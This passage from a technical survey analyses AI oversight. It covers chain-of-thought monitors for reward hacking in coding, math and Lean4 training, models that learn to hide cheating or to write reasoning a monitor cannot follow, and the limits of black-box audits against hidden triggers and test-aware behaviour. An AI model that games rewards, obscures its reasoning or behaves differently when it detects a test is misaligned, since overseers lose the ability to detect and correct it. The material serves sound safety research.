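- Lean4 asks for a translation of a mathematical statement into Lean 4, a formal language that a computer can check. The reward requires only that the translation compiles, so an empty statement such as "True" earns it. A separate language model judges whether the translation is faithful.

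They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on MBPP and BigMath, and a coding version of it on Lean4. A monitor, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read the reasoning but not the answer and judged whether the model being trained intended to cheat. In some runs, that model earned an extra reward whenever the monitor found no intent to cheat.

The training method samples 16 responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of the group. These 16 responses also supply an estimate of the information that the reasoning carries about the output. For response i,

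Îᵢ = ln π(oᵢ|zᵢ,x) − ln [(1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ|zₖ,x)]

The first term uses the output's probability after its own reasoning, and the second uses its average probability after all 16 reasoning texts, including its own. If an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the estimate is 2.11 nats. If it is equally probable after all 16, the estimate is zero. The estimate can't exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats, even if the reasoning carries more information. Its expected value is at most the true I(O;Z|X).

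To compute the reward, Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by output length, so that longer outputs do not receive larger rewards, then multiply it by a constant and cap it. The reward needs no labels showing which responses cheat. For comparison, they trained other models with an oracle reward, which uses such labels to reward reasoning that leads the monitor to the correct verdict.

### Negative estimates

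On BigMath, the average estimate was −0.116 for models trained on the task reward alone and −0.160 for those also rewarded for satisfying the monitor. The standard deviation across three runs was about 0.02 in both cases, so variation between runs alone does not explain the negative estimates.

True mutual information cannot be negative, because it is an average of divergences. A single estimate can be negative if an output is less probable after its own reasoning than after the others. The estimator's average should still not be negative if its probabilities are correct and it does not divide by length. Each estimate equals ln 16 minus the surprise, in nats, of someone trying to identify which of the 16 reasoning texts led to the output. With correct probabilities, that person's average surprise is at most ln 16, which is what it would be if they guessed blindly.

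Dividing by length could make the average negative, since it gives short outputs more weight. A temperature mismatch could also make it negative. The models generated responses at temperature 1.2, so if the scoring used temperature 1, its probabilities were not those that produced the outputs. Whatever the cause, the estimates can still rank responses for training, but they can't be used as values of I(O;Z|X) in the bound on uplift.

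### Monitor accuracy and the commoner verdict

The table gives the average results at the end of training. The last column, calculated from the cheating rate, is the accuracy of always giving whichever verdict is right more often, without reading anything.

| Task | Rewards | Cheating | Monitor accuracy | Commoner verdict (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task | 95.7% | 92.5% | 95.7% |
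| MBPP | Task, monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 72.0% |
| MBPP | Task, monitor, information | 11.9% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| MBPP | Task, monitor, oracle | 5.5% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| MBPP | Honest success only | 7.0% | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| BigMath | Task | 99.1% | 31.9% | 99.1% |
| BigMath | Task, monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | 96.9% |
| BigMath | Task, monitor, information | 1.3% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| BigMath | Task, monitor, oracle | 0.6% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
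| BigMath | Honest success only | 2.6% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| Lean4 | Task | 85.1% | 16.0% | 85.1% |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor, information | 25.8% | 51.2% | 74.2% |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor, oracle | 6.3% | 80.8% | 93.7% |
| Lean4 | Honest success only | 7.2% | 78.7% | 92.8% |

The monitor beats the constant verdict in only one of the 15 rows, MBPP with the information reward, and by only 0.8 points. An ideal reader of the prompt does at least as well as the constant verdict, so in the other 14 rows the monitor was no more accurate than that reader. High accuracy is not evidence of uplift when nearly all of a model's outputs are of one kind. On MBPP with the task reward alone, for example, the monitor is right 92.5% of the time, but always answering "cheating" would be right 95.7% of the time.

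The same problem affects the improvement from the information reward. On MBPP, adding this reward to the task and monitor rewards raised the monitor's accuracy from 28.5% to 88.9%. Always answering "not cheating" would have raised accuracy from 28.0% to 88.1%, because the model cheated so much less. On BigMath, the monitor with the information reward made errors on 5.7% of responses, but only 1.3% of responses cheated. Most of its errors were therefore false alarms, and at most 18% of its alarms could have been correct.

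This comparison does not show that the reasoning was uninformative. An ideal monitor might have done better with the same text, and accuracy can miss useful information about rare events, as in the example with one cheating program in 20. Giving the same verdict every time also requires knowing which verdict is more common. A developer who sees only the visible tests on MBPP would not know that 95.7% of the programs cheat, but would learn this from a monitor that flags nearly all of them. On BigMath with the task reward, however, the monitor is right only 31.9% of the time and would mislead the developer. That training did not reward the model for deceiving the monitor, yet the model's reasoning looked genuine while its answers exploited the flaw in the checker.

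The information reward had a much clearer effect on the models' behavior. Adding it to the task and monitor rewards raised honest success from 25.4% to 71.2% on MBPP, from 1.4% to 19.0% on BigMath and from 0.6% to 23.3% on Lean4. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Anwar and colleagues claimed that their methods significantly improve monitor accuracy. In the abstract of the October 2026 revision, they claim instead that the information reward prevents the model from obscuring its reasoning and helps reduce cheating, which fits these figures better.

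### Raising the estimate without helping the monitor

A model could earn the information reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. On Lean4, 53% of the reasoning texts from models trained with the information reward contained the complete answer, while none from models rewarded only for honest success did. Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied passages and ran the monitor again. Its accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on any of the three tasks, so copying does not explain the monitor's results.

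They also tried to provoke the behaviour in a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on science questions. When they told the model in the prompt that the grader rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, the share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The average estimate rose only from 0.051 to 0.064, because repeating an answer adds little to the estimate when the other reasoning texts make the same answer probable.

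A private code is a more serious problem. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so it also favors reasoning that the model can interpret but the monitor can't. Anwar and colleagues tested this on simple equations with a smaller Qwen model, which they rewarded for solving the equation while convincing the monitor that it would fail. In one of five runs with the information reward, the model stopped trying to deceive the monitor and wrote out its steps clearly. In three, it partly deceived the monitor, for instance by including mistakes in its reasoning that it ignored in its answer. In the fifth, it wrote text that the monitor could not follow. That run had by far the highest information estimate, but the model solved few of the equations.

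### Counting hits and false alarms

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report how often a monitor flags cheating programs on MBPP and how often it flags others, which accuracy alone does not show. They started with a model that had learned to cheat and hide it, and trained it further on the information reward, with no reward for solving the task or satisfying the monitor. They concentrated the reward on the least informative reasoning texts. They also limited how far the model could change its outputs after a given reasoning text, which makes it harder to give old phrases a new private meaning.

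Before this training, the monitor flagged 9 of 663 cheating programs and 3 of 105 others, so it flagged cheating programs at a lower rate than the others. These counts give an accuracy of 14.5%, compared with 86.3% for always answering "cheating". After the training, it flagged 369 of 1,023 cheating programs and 108 of 2,817 others across five runs. Those counts give an accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 73.4% for always answering "not cheating".

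The result depended on the limit. With no limit, the monitor caught a larger share of the cheating programs, 132 of 246, but it also flagged 435 of the 2,058 other programs. Its accuracy was 76.2%, below the 89.3% of the constant verdict. The monitor beat the constant verdict at three of the four limits the researchers tried.

When the original model wrote code from the further-trained models' reasoning, its programs passed all the tests 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. The reasoning text therefore influenced the code rather than merely justifying it.

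The monitor in this experiment read only the reasoning, so its flags are a processed version of that text. The pooled counts from the five runs imply that the flags carry about 0.12 bits of information about cheating. By the data processing inequality, the reasoning carries at least as much. Some of this may be information about which task the model was working on, which a reader of the prompt would already have.

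## Monitors with limited computing power

An encrypted message can contain all the information in the original text and still be useless to someone without the secret key. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, the public key, which anyone may know, includes a number that is the product of two secret primes. In a toy version, the number is 33. The sender cubes the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, so the message 4 becomes 31. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that raising 31 to the seventh power, and again keeping the remainder, recovers the original 4. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

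If a message is encrypted with a method that relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, a monitor with unlimited computing power could factor the number and read the message. As Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, the encrypted text therefore carries as much Shannon information as the plain text about anything a monitor might want to predict, although a real reader gets practically nothing from it. If the sender instead encrypts the message with a random key that is as long as the message, kept secret and used only once, the encrypted text alone carries no information about the message, so even unlimited computing power would not help a monitor without the key.

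Whether data look random also depends on the reader. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed, of 128 bits for example, into a much longer sequence, such as a million bits. The seed determines the sequence, so its entropy is at most 128 bits. But as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, no efficient reader without the seed can tell the output of a secure generator from true coin tosses. (Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of cryptography relies on them.)

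### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the ideal monitor with a set V of predictors, which are the ones a given monitor is able to use. Each predictor f reads the text T and gives a probability for every value of the hidden property S. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 90%, 1 bit for 50% and 3.3 bits for 10%. The *predictive V-information* is the amount by which reading the text reduces the lowest average loss that the set can achieve:

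H_V(S|T) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[T](S)

I_V(T→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|T)

H_V(S) is the lowest average loss without the text. (Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, which predictors may approach without reaching.) V must also allow a monitor to ignore the text. If a predictor in V gives a set of probabilities for one input, V must contain a predictor that gives those same probabilities for every input. Usable information is therefore never negative.

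For any predictor, the average loss is H(S|T) plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities of S given the text to the predictor's own. An unrestricted monitor can use the true probabilities, which makes the divergence zero, so its lowest loss is H(S|T). Its lowest loss without the text is H(S), and the difference is the ordinary mutual information I(S;T). If V is restricted but includes the predictor that always gives the correct base rates, then

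I_V(T→S) = I(S;T) − (lowest average divergence that V can achieve)

Usable information then cannot exceed Shannon information. Unlike mutual information, it depends on which variable is used to predict the other, which is why the formula has an arrow. For example, anyone can use an RSA public key to calculate the encrypted text from the plain text, but recovering the plain text without the private key is hard.

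### A false report that a linear monitor cannot detect

Suppose that a coding agent's output shows whether it edited a file (B₁) and includes a report of whether it did (B₂). The two bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. S is 1 if the report is false and 0 if it is true, so S is the exclusive-or of B₁ and B₂.

A linear monitor adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, here c + w₁B₁ + w₂B₂, then uses the two-class softmax formula to convert this score into a probability that rises smoothly as the score increases.

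| Edited (B₁) | Report claims an edit (B₂) | Report false (S) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | c + w₂ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | c + w₁ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | c + w₁ + w₂ |

The monitor needs high scores for the two false reports and low scores for the two true ones. But the scores in each pair add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, so the average score is the same for false and true reports whatever the weights. The loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores around their average cannot reduce it. The loss is lowest when all four scores are zero, which means always answering 50%. The loss is then 1 bit with or without the output, so the usable information is zero. The Shannon information is 1 bit, because the output determines S.

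Now suppose that a preprocessor compares the two bits and passes on only whether they differ. A linear monitor can give this single bit a large weight and bring its loss as close to zero as it likes, so it gets the full bit of information. Even an unreliable preprocessor helps. If its comparison is wrong 10% of the time, the result carries only 0.531 bits of Shannon information, but the monitor can use all of it:

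| What the linear monitor reads | Shannon information | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| The two original bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| An exact comparison | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A comparison with 10% errors | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

A summary can therefore contain less Shannon information than the original but more information that a weak monitor can use. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information in violation of the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) say more carefully in *Data Checklist* that processing can make existing information more usable without creating new information. The inequality applies to the Shannon information column, where no processed version exceeds the original.

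The theorem does not carry over to restricted monitors because they cannot always do the preprocessor's computation themselves. The linear monitor, for example, can't compare two bits. If V contained every predictor that first runs a given deterministic summariser and then applies a rule from V, that summariser could not increase usable information. The choice of loss does not cause the exception. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves a data processing inequality for any loss with a finite set of possible actions, provided that the monitor may use any decision rule.

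### Two sources of error

V-information describes the best predictor in a set, and the monitor in use may be much worse. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that both have one bit of usable information, although one is never wrong and the other is wrong half the time.

Anwar and colleagues analyse the errors of a particular monitor that reads a model's reasoning. They treat it as doing two things: predicting which outputs might follow the reasoning, and judging whether each of those outputs would have the property Y. Where the ideal monitor uses the true probabilities, π(o|x,z) and g(y|x,o), the real monitor uses approximations, q(o|x,z) and v(y|x,o). Its *misspecification error*, ε, is the average divergence from the ideal monitor's probabilities for Y to its own. This error has an upper limit:

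ε ≤ average D(π‖q) + average D(g‖v)

The first term is the *information gap*, the error in predicting the output from the reasoning. The second is the *elicitation error*, the error in judging the output. If ε is measured in nats, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below that of the ideal monitor.

The proof uses the data processing inequality. The ideal and the real monitor each have a joint distribution over outputs and verdicts, and by the chain rule the divergence between these distributions is the sum of the two terms. Keeping only the verdict is a form of processing, so it cannot increase the divergence.

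Suppose that 70% of the programs that could follow a certain plan would cheat, but the monitor expects only 40% of them to. It would recognise any cheating program, so its elicitation error is zero, and its information gap is 0.184 nats. It answers "not cheating" and is right 30% of the time, compared with 70% for the ideal monitor. It therefore loses 40 percentage points of accuracy, while the formula's upper bound on the loss is 61 points. If the monitor expected 49%, it would give the same answer and lose the same accuracy, but the bound would be only 43 points.

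The two errors can also cancel. If the monitor that expects 40% also gives every honest program a 50% probability of cheating, its overall estimate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, which is correct. Its misspecification error is zero, although the information gap and the elicitation error add to 0.39 nats. Good performance therefore does not prove that a monitor predicts or judges outputs well, and a change in the model's behaviour could expose both errors.

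Anwar and colleagues suggest reducing the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the model's prompts, reasoning and outputs. To reduce elicitation error, they suggest using a more capable monitor, giving it more computation for each judgement, or finding better ways to get it to apply the abilities it has.

They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, citing monitors that accepted misleading justifications or followed instructions planted in the text they were checking. A model could in principle write text that only it can understand, and the information gap could then become the larger error.

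This expectation has not been measured, and one of the paper's results seems to be evidence against it. In the BigMath experiment with the task reward alone, nearly all the answers cheated, but the reasoning before them looked genuine. A monitor that expects honest answers after such reasoning has a large information gap, even if it would recognise every cheating answer. The gap can arise without a hidden message if the monitor is unfamiliar with the model's habits.

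Using the model itself to predict its outputs removes the information gap. A developer could stop the model after its reasoning, sample 100 possible answers and have a separate monitor judge them. The only remaining errors would be the elicitation error and a sampling error, which is typically about 5 percentage points if the model cheats in 70% of the possible answers.

### When reasoning is easier to judge than the output

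An ideal monitor gets at least as much information about a property of the output from the output as from the reasoning, but a weaker monitor can get more from the reasoning. Suppose the agent in the earlier example states in its reasoning whether its report will be false, and is right 90% of the time. Either monitor gets 0.531 bits from the reasoning, while the output gives the ideal monitor 1 bit and the linear monitor nothing.

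Anwar and colleagues give a general condition for such a reversal. It uses a conditional form of V-information, which counts only what a text adds to the prompt:

I_V(Z→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z)

*Conditional probing* (2021) works with the same idea, measuring usable information beyond a baseline. Let δ_Z be the difference between the average loss of the actual reasoning monitor and that of the best predictor in V, and let δ_O be the same difference for the output monitor. The reasoning monitor then has an average loss at least γ lower than the output monitor's if

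I_V(Z→Y|X) − I_V(O→Y|X) ≥ δ_Z + δ_O + γ

If both actual monitors in the example are 0.1 bits worse than the best linear ones, the condition guarantees the reasoning monitor an advantage of 0.331 bits. The true advantage is larger, at 0.531 bits. An intermediate step in the proof gives its exact size:

advantage = I_V(Z→Y|X) − I_V(O→Y|X) + δ_O − δ_Z

The output monitor's shortcomings make it easier for the reasoning monitor to do better, but the published condition treats them as making it harder. The condition is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary. It also concerns average log loss, and a monitor with lower log loss can still give the wrong verdict more often, for example if the other monitor is usually right but badly overconfident when wrong.

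### The choice of monitor class

Usable information depends on the chosen set of predictors, so a low value guarantees nothing against a monitor outside that set. Even small changes to the set can change the value. Suppose the linear monitor is allowed to give one probability when its score is above a threshold and another when it is below. It can then flag every case except the one with no edit and no claim of an edit. The monitor is right three times out of four, and the usable information in the two original bits rises from 0 to 0.311 bits.

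Xu and colleagues tested methods that train features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, from one type of neural network. On three datasets, the methods hid the attribute well from the type used in training but failed to hide it from other types.

*LEACE* (2023) describes a method with a stronger guarantee that no linear predictor can use the processed features to beat the best constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that such guarantees do not extend to nonlinear predictors. They also hold only for the data used to fit the method, so a probe may still beat chance on new data.

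Later processing can make a hidden attribute usable again. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that an attribute hidden from linear readers can reappear in the labels that a linear classifier assigns, if the classifier has more than two labels. In the agent example, a linear classifier with four labels can identify each combination of edit and report, and a second linear monitor can then weight each label separately to tell whether the report is false.

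A low measured value may also underestimate what the chosen set of predictors can do, because training does not always find the best one. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) tested features using two kinds of nonlinear classifier, with several settings or training runs for each. It found sensitive information that earlier tests had missed, mainly because those tests used classifiers that were hard to train.

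Xu and colleagues regard the dependence on a chosen set of predictors as an advantage, because it makes the assumptions about the reader explicit. An operator deciding how to present transcripts to a particular monitor needs to know what that monitor can use, which Shannon information does not measure. Xu and colleagues also prove that V-information can be estimated from examples with a known margin of error if the set of predictors is not too complex, whereas Shannon information is hard to estimate for complex data.

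Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) use this dependence to compare readers in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. They studied product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and measured how much a listing's text helps a language model predict whether an AI agent would select the product. The usable information was 0.143 bits higher in listings created after ChatGPT's release than in earlier ones. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information that people could use. A single figure for Shannon information could not have described this difference between readers. The data are observational, so they do not establish why sellers' texts changed.

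This answers the objection to the measure, but not the worry about stronger monitors. Cryptographers address that worry by considering all efficient readers and basing their guarantees on problems they believe are hard. Ordinary text from a language model has no such guarantee, so the failure of every monitor tried so far is weak evidence that the text lacks the information.

A monitor's success is much stronger evidence than its failure. If a monitor extracts 0.3 bits of information about S from new transcripts, measured against the correct base rates, then the transcripts carry at least 0.3 bits of Shannon information about S, apart from sampling error. Any larger set of predictors that includes this monitor can extract at least as much.

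The possibility of stronger monitors is also a reason to keep the original text when a weak monitor reads a summary. In the agent example, the comparison with 10% errors is the better input for a linear monitor. But if the operator keeps only that comparison, no future monitor can recover more than 0.531 bits. Keeping the output as well would let a later monitor that can compare the edit with the report recover the full bit.

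## Theorems on testing a model by queries

If a model with a secret loyalty and a clean model would answer every test question with exactly the same probabilities, the answers contain no information about which model wrote them, and even an ideal monitor can only guess.

Other questions might still distinguish the two models. The number of questions an auditor needs depends on how the models differ and what the auditor knows about deployment. These factors also determine whether an auditor with access to the model's internals needs to ask questions at all.

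### Models that pass the same tests

A hypothesis here describes how a model would reply in every possible conversation. One hypothesis might be that a model always refuses to help with fraud, and another that it refuses except when the request comes through one company's software. For a given test, the *indistinguishability set* of a hypothesis contains every hypothesis that would produce the same distribution of transcripts. The test can *verify* a property only if the property holds under all the hypotheses in that set or under none of them. If every request in the test comes through an ordinary chat window, both fraud hypotheses are in the same set, so passing the test does not verify that the model always refuses.

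The general theorem has three assumptions:

- The test covers a finite set of conversations and leaves others out.
- A model's behaviour can depend on signs of being tested, such as a standard opening instruction.
- Two of the possible hypotheses agree on every conversation in the test but differ elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no method of judging the transcripts can tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a transcript is the product of the tester's probabilities for each question and the model's probabilities for each reply. The tester's factors are the same under both hypotheses, because the tester chooses questions without knowing which one is true. The model's factors are the same by the third assumption, so every transcript has the same probability under both.

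The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, so the theorem matters only if real models include such pairs. At least one fine-tuned language model shows that they exist, but not that ordinary training produces models like it.

The proof does not need the second assumption, because two models can differ on untested prompts even if neither reacts to signs of testing. An auditor might find such a difference by testing more widely. But if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, further tests with the same signs leave the indistinguishability set unchanged.

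### Limits on reacting to a test

The data processing inequality also limits how differently a model can behave when someone is testing it. Let R record whether a conversation is a test or real use, let Z be everything the model receives as input, and let A be its reply. If the same model runs in both settings, its reply depends on R only through its input:

R → Z → A, so I(A;R) ≤ I(Z;R)

Total variation distance also obeys the data processing inequality, which gives a more practical limit. Suppose an input is equally likely to come from a test or from real use, and an ideal guesser identifies its source 55% of the time. The total variation distance between test inputs and real inputs is then 0.1, so a behaviour that never occurs in tests can occur in at most 10% of real conversations.

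10% is far too high to be reassuring for a serious harm. It is also hard to show that no guesser could be right more than 55% of the time. Still, if auditors draw test inputs from real use and reproduce them completely, including tool call results, the inputs give the model no sign that it is being tested.

### Rare triggers

In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how badly an auditor can misjudge a model that misbehaves on inputs that are rare in tests but common in deployment. The model has an internal switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. It replies exactly as a safe model would only when the switch is off. Srivastava calls this *latent context conditioning*. The model need not be deceptive. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

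Triggers make up at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of deployment inputs. Each reply has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs. The auditor draws m test inputs at random, sees the replies, and estimates the deployment risk, which is the average loss in deployment.

The proof uses Le Cam's two-point method, which compares two possibilities that the data can barely distinguish but that require very different answers. In this proof, the two possibilities are a safe model and a model with the switch.

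1. The two models reply differently only to triggers, so the total variation distance between their replies to one random test input is at most ε.
2. The probability that m random test inputs include no trigger is at least (1−ε)ᵐ, and without a trigger the replies are the same. The total variation distance between the two full sets of replies is therefore at most 1 − (1−ε)ᵐ.
3. In deployment, the models' risks differ by at least δL.
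4. If both models are equally likely, even the best guesser picks the wrong one with probability at least ½(1−ε)ᵐ. An estimate that is closer to the wrong model's risk is off by at least δL/2.

Multiplying the two quantities in the last step gives a lower bound on the expected error. Whatever method the auditor uses, its expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1−ε)ᵐ

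Suppose 1 test input in 10,000 is a trigger, half of deployment inputs are triggers, and L is 1. With 1,000 queries, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11.

The bound can be doubled because, for any estimate, the distances to the two models' risks add up to at least δL. The same argument then gives (δL/2)(1−ε)ᵐ, which is 0.23 in the example. Suppose the safe model has a risk of 0 and the other a risk of 0.5. An auditor who knows this but runs no tests can answer 0.25 and be off by 0.25 either way. After 1,000 tests, the best policy is to answer 0.5 if a trigger has appeared and about 0.24 if not. For either model, the tests reduce the expected error only from 0.25 to about 0.24.

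The auditor needs 1/ε queries on average to see the first trigger, or 10,000 in the example. To see at least one with probability 1 − η, it is enough to make

m = ln(1/η)/ε

queries. For a 95% chance, η is 0.05 and the auditor needs about 30,000 queries. A 99% chance takes about 46,000, while 1,000 queries give a chance of only 9.5%. The auditor must also recognise the bad behaviour when it appears, which may be difficult if it is a subtle mistake in a long program.

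These large numbers come from the mismatch between tests and deployment. If the auditor could draw inputs from deployment, where half are triggers, five queries would give a 97% chance of seeing one. The mismatch must also be large for the bound to matter. With these values of ε and δ, the total variation distance between test and deployment inputs is at least 0.4999, so an ideal guesser shown a single input could identify its setting at least about 75% of the time. Such a mismatch is plausible for a car that moves from dry roads to snow, but less plausible for a chatbot that a company tests on last week's conversations, unless its users change.

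### Auditors who choose their questions

Auditors do not have to pick questions at random, and they can use earlier answers to decide what to ask next. Srivastava's bound for these adaptive auditors is

(εL/4)(1−mε)

The proof uses a random set of triggers, drawn so that any new input has probability ε of being a trigger, however the auditor chooses it. The probability of finding a trigger in m queries is therefore at most mε.

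With the same numbers as before, the bound is only 0.0000225. A randomly chosen set of triggers makes up, on average, the same small fraction ε of deployment inputs, so the unsafe model's average risk is 0.0001 above the safe model's. An auditor who assumed the model was safe without testing it would be off by that amount on average. The adaptive bound therefore gives no reason to expect errors as large as those in the passive case.

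Large errors are possible if deployment supplies a trigger that the auditor does not know. Suppose the trigger is a six-digit code that appears in half of all deployment conversations. An auditor who tries 1,000 codes has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and the improved two-point argument gives a worst-case error of at least 0.2498. More computing power would not help this auditor, but a million queries would. Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can be unsafe on every deployment input even though efficient testers without a secret key have at most a negligible advantage in telling it from a safe model.

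### When queries are enough

All these bounds are worst-case. They show that the auditor fails on some model, but Srivastava states that they do not imply that typical trained models have such a switch. A modest number of queries is enough to answer some questions.

Suppose a monitor queries a model to test whether it is a known clean version or one specified suspect. Let d be the average total variation distance between the two models' replies to a random test prompt. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that with N queries, a test's probability of raising the alarm is at most N·d higher for the suspect than for the clean version. No number of queries can distinguish the models if d is zero, but otherwise on the order of 1/d² queries are enough for any fixed error rate.

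The number of queries the auditor needs for a given d depends on the kind of difference. If d is 0.01 because the suspect gives an unmistakable reply to 1% of prompts, about 300 queries give a 95% chance of seeing one. If instead the suspect answers "yes" to every question 51% of the time and the clean model 50%, d is again 0.01, but the auditor needs about 27,000 queries to keep both kinds of error at 5%. Repeated queries work here because every reply carries a little information. The auditor needs to know which replies the suspect favours, so the result does not guarantee that 1/d² queries will find an unknown change.

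Another question is how well a model performs on average. If an auditor draws prompts at random from the distribution of interest, the average score on those prompts converges on the model's true average, whatever is inside the model. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, extend this to several environments, such as different groups of users. When k environments have nothing in common, the number of queries needed to estimate all the averages to within t grows at least in proportion to k/t². When they overlap, an auditor can draw prompts from one shared distribution and reweight the scores for each environment. The number of queries needed is then at most on the order of

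(1 + V) · ln(k/η)/t²

where η is the allowed probability of failure and V measures how far the environments are from the best shared distribution. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between two distributions.

In the example with rare triggers, suppose the test and deployment environments differ only in how common the triggers are. An auditor who knows both environments can draw half of the prompts from each. V is about 0.33, so the requirement is only a third higher than if the environments were identical. Reweighting prompts from the original test environment alone would multiply it by 2,500. On average, one in four prompts in the mixed sample contains a trigger, so 11 queries, rather than 30,000, give a 95% chance of seeing one. The auditor needs to know what deployment will be like, which Wu and colleagues assume, but does not need to look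 inside the model.

Finite testing is much less effective for claims about every input. Wu and colleagues consider models that are Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit with n input bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and it may be wrong on any M of them. No method can reliably tell a circuit with M errors from a perfect one with far fewer than 2ⁿ/M queries, which is about 10,500 queries for 20 bits and 100 errors. This limit can hold even if the auditor makes more queries than the circuit's description has bits.

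Knowing the model's structure can remove this difficulty. If an auditor knows that a system computes a weighted sum of two numbers plus a constant, three well-chosen queries determine its output for every input. Nobody has a comparably simple description of a large language model.

### Whether internal access removes the limit

Srivastava argues that an auditor can bypass the limits on black-box testing by using a probe that detects whether the switch is on. The probe's quality, γ, is the fraction of triggers it detects plus the fraction of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. To estimate the deployment risk to within t, with failure probability at most η, Srivastava claims that it is enough to have

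m = 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²t²)

inputs from deployment and the same number from the test distribution. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. With t = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 15,400 inputs of each kind.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the probe, because the black-box auditor has no inputs from deployment. If it had them and could score the replies, it could average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, this takes ln(2/η)/(2t²) inputs, or 185 in the example. That is less than 2% of the number the earlier formula requires, and the auditor would not need a probe.

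The derivation also contains an error. Suppose a probe never raises a false alarm but misses half of the triggers, so γ is 0.5. The inputs it flags are all triggers, so their average loss needs no correction, but Srivastava's formula doubles it. If every trigger has a loss of 1, the formula returns 2, which is above the maximum possible loss. More data would not remove this bias, so the paper has not established its white-box guarantee.

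A better argument for internal access is that the weights contain the relevant information even when every test transcript lacks it. A model that checks each prompt for a trigger may leave traces of that check in its activations on harmless prompts too. An auditor might find those traces without seeing a trigger, although none of these theorems guarantees it.

An auditor with partial access to a model's internals can find a direction that controls a behaviour without finding how the model represents it. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* studies vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and often interpret as the model's internal representation of a trait. The paper proves that someone with access to a single layer cannot tell from a vector's effect on behaviour which vector, if any, represents the trait, because many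 different vectors have the same effect. In experiments, changing a vector in directions perpendicular to the original preserved 95% to 100% of its effect.

Some hidden properties, however, can be determined from the weights but not from any number of queries. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no black-box test can guarantee that a model will still behave well after further training, even after a single step on harmless data. This is because models that give identical replies to every input can have different weights, and so training can change them differently.

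Two models can answer every query identically and still respond differently to the same training. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁ · w₂ · x. It returns its input unchanged if the weights are 1 and 1, and also if they are 10 and 0.1. Each version then takes one step of ordinary gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1 and a target output of 2 for the input 1. The first now multiplies its input by 1.21 and the second by about 11.01. No query before the training step could have revealed this difference, but an auditor with the weights could find it by copying each model, running the training step and testing the result.

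Bakman and colleagues also produced language models that pass standard tests but misbehave after one harmless update. They trained the models to do this, so the experiments do not show how common the problem is. An auditor with the weights would have to choose which updates to try, since a model that behaves well after one may misbehave after another.

Training a model can also expose behaviour that it already has. *Limited-parameter finetuning* retrains a model while allowing few of its parameters to change, and it can identify a hidden behaviour even if the auditor does not know what triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) demonstrates this as a proof of concept. The auditor needs examples of the kind of behaviour to look for, and the method does not recover the trigger. Its rates of false alarms and missed behaviours are unknown.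 If the developer allowed outsiders to fine-tune the model and query the result, an auditor could use the method without reading the model's activations.

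## Experiments that read a model at different stages

In exact arithmetic, the step from a prompt to a model's activations loses no information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a standard language model gives any two different prompts different vectors at the last token. That vector therefore identifies the whole prompt, however many layers the model has.

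### From prompt to activations

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights.

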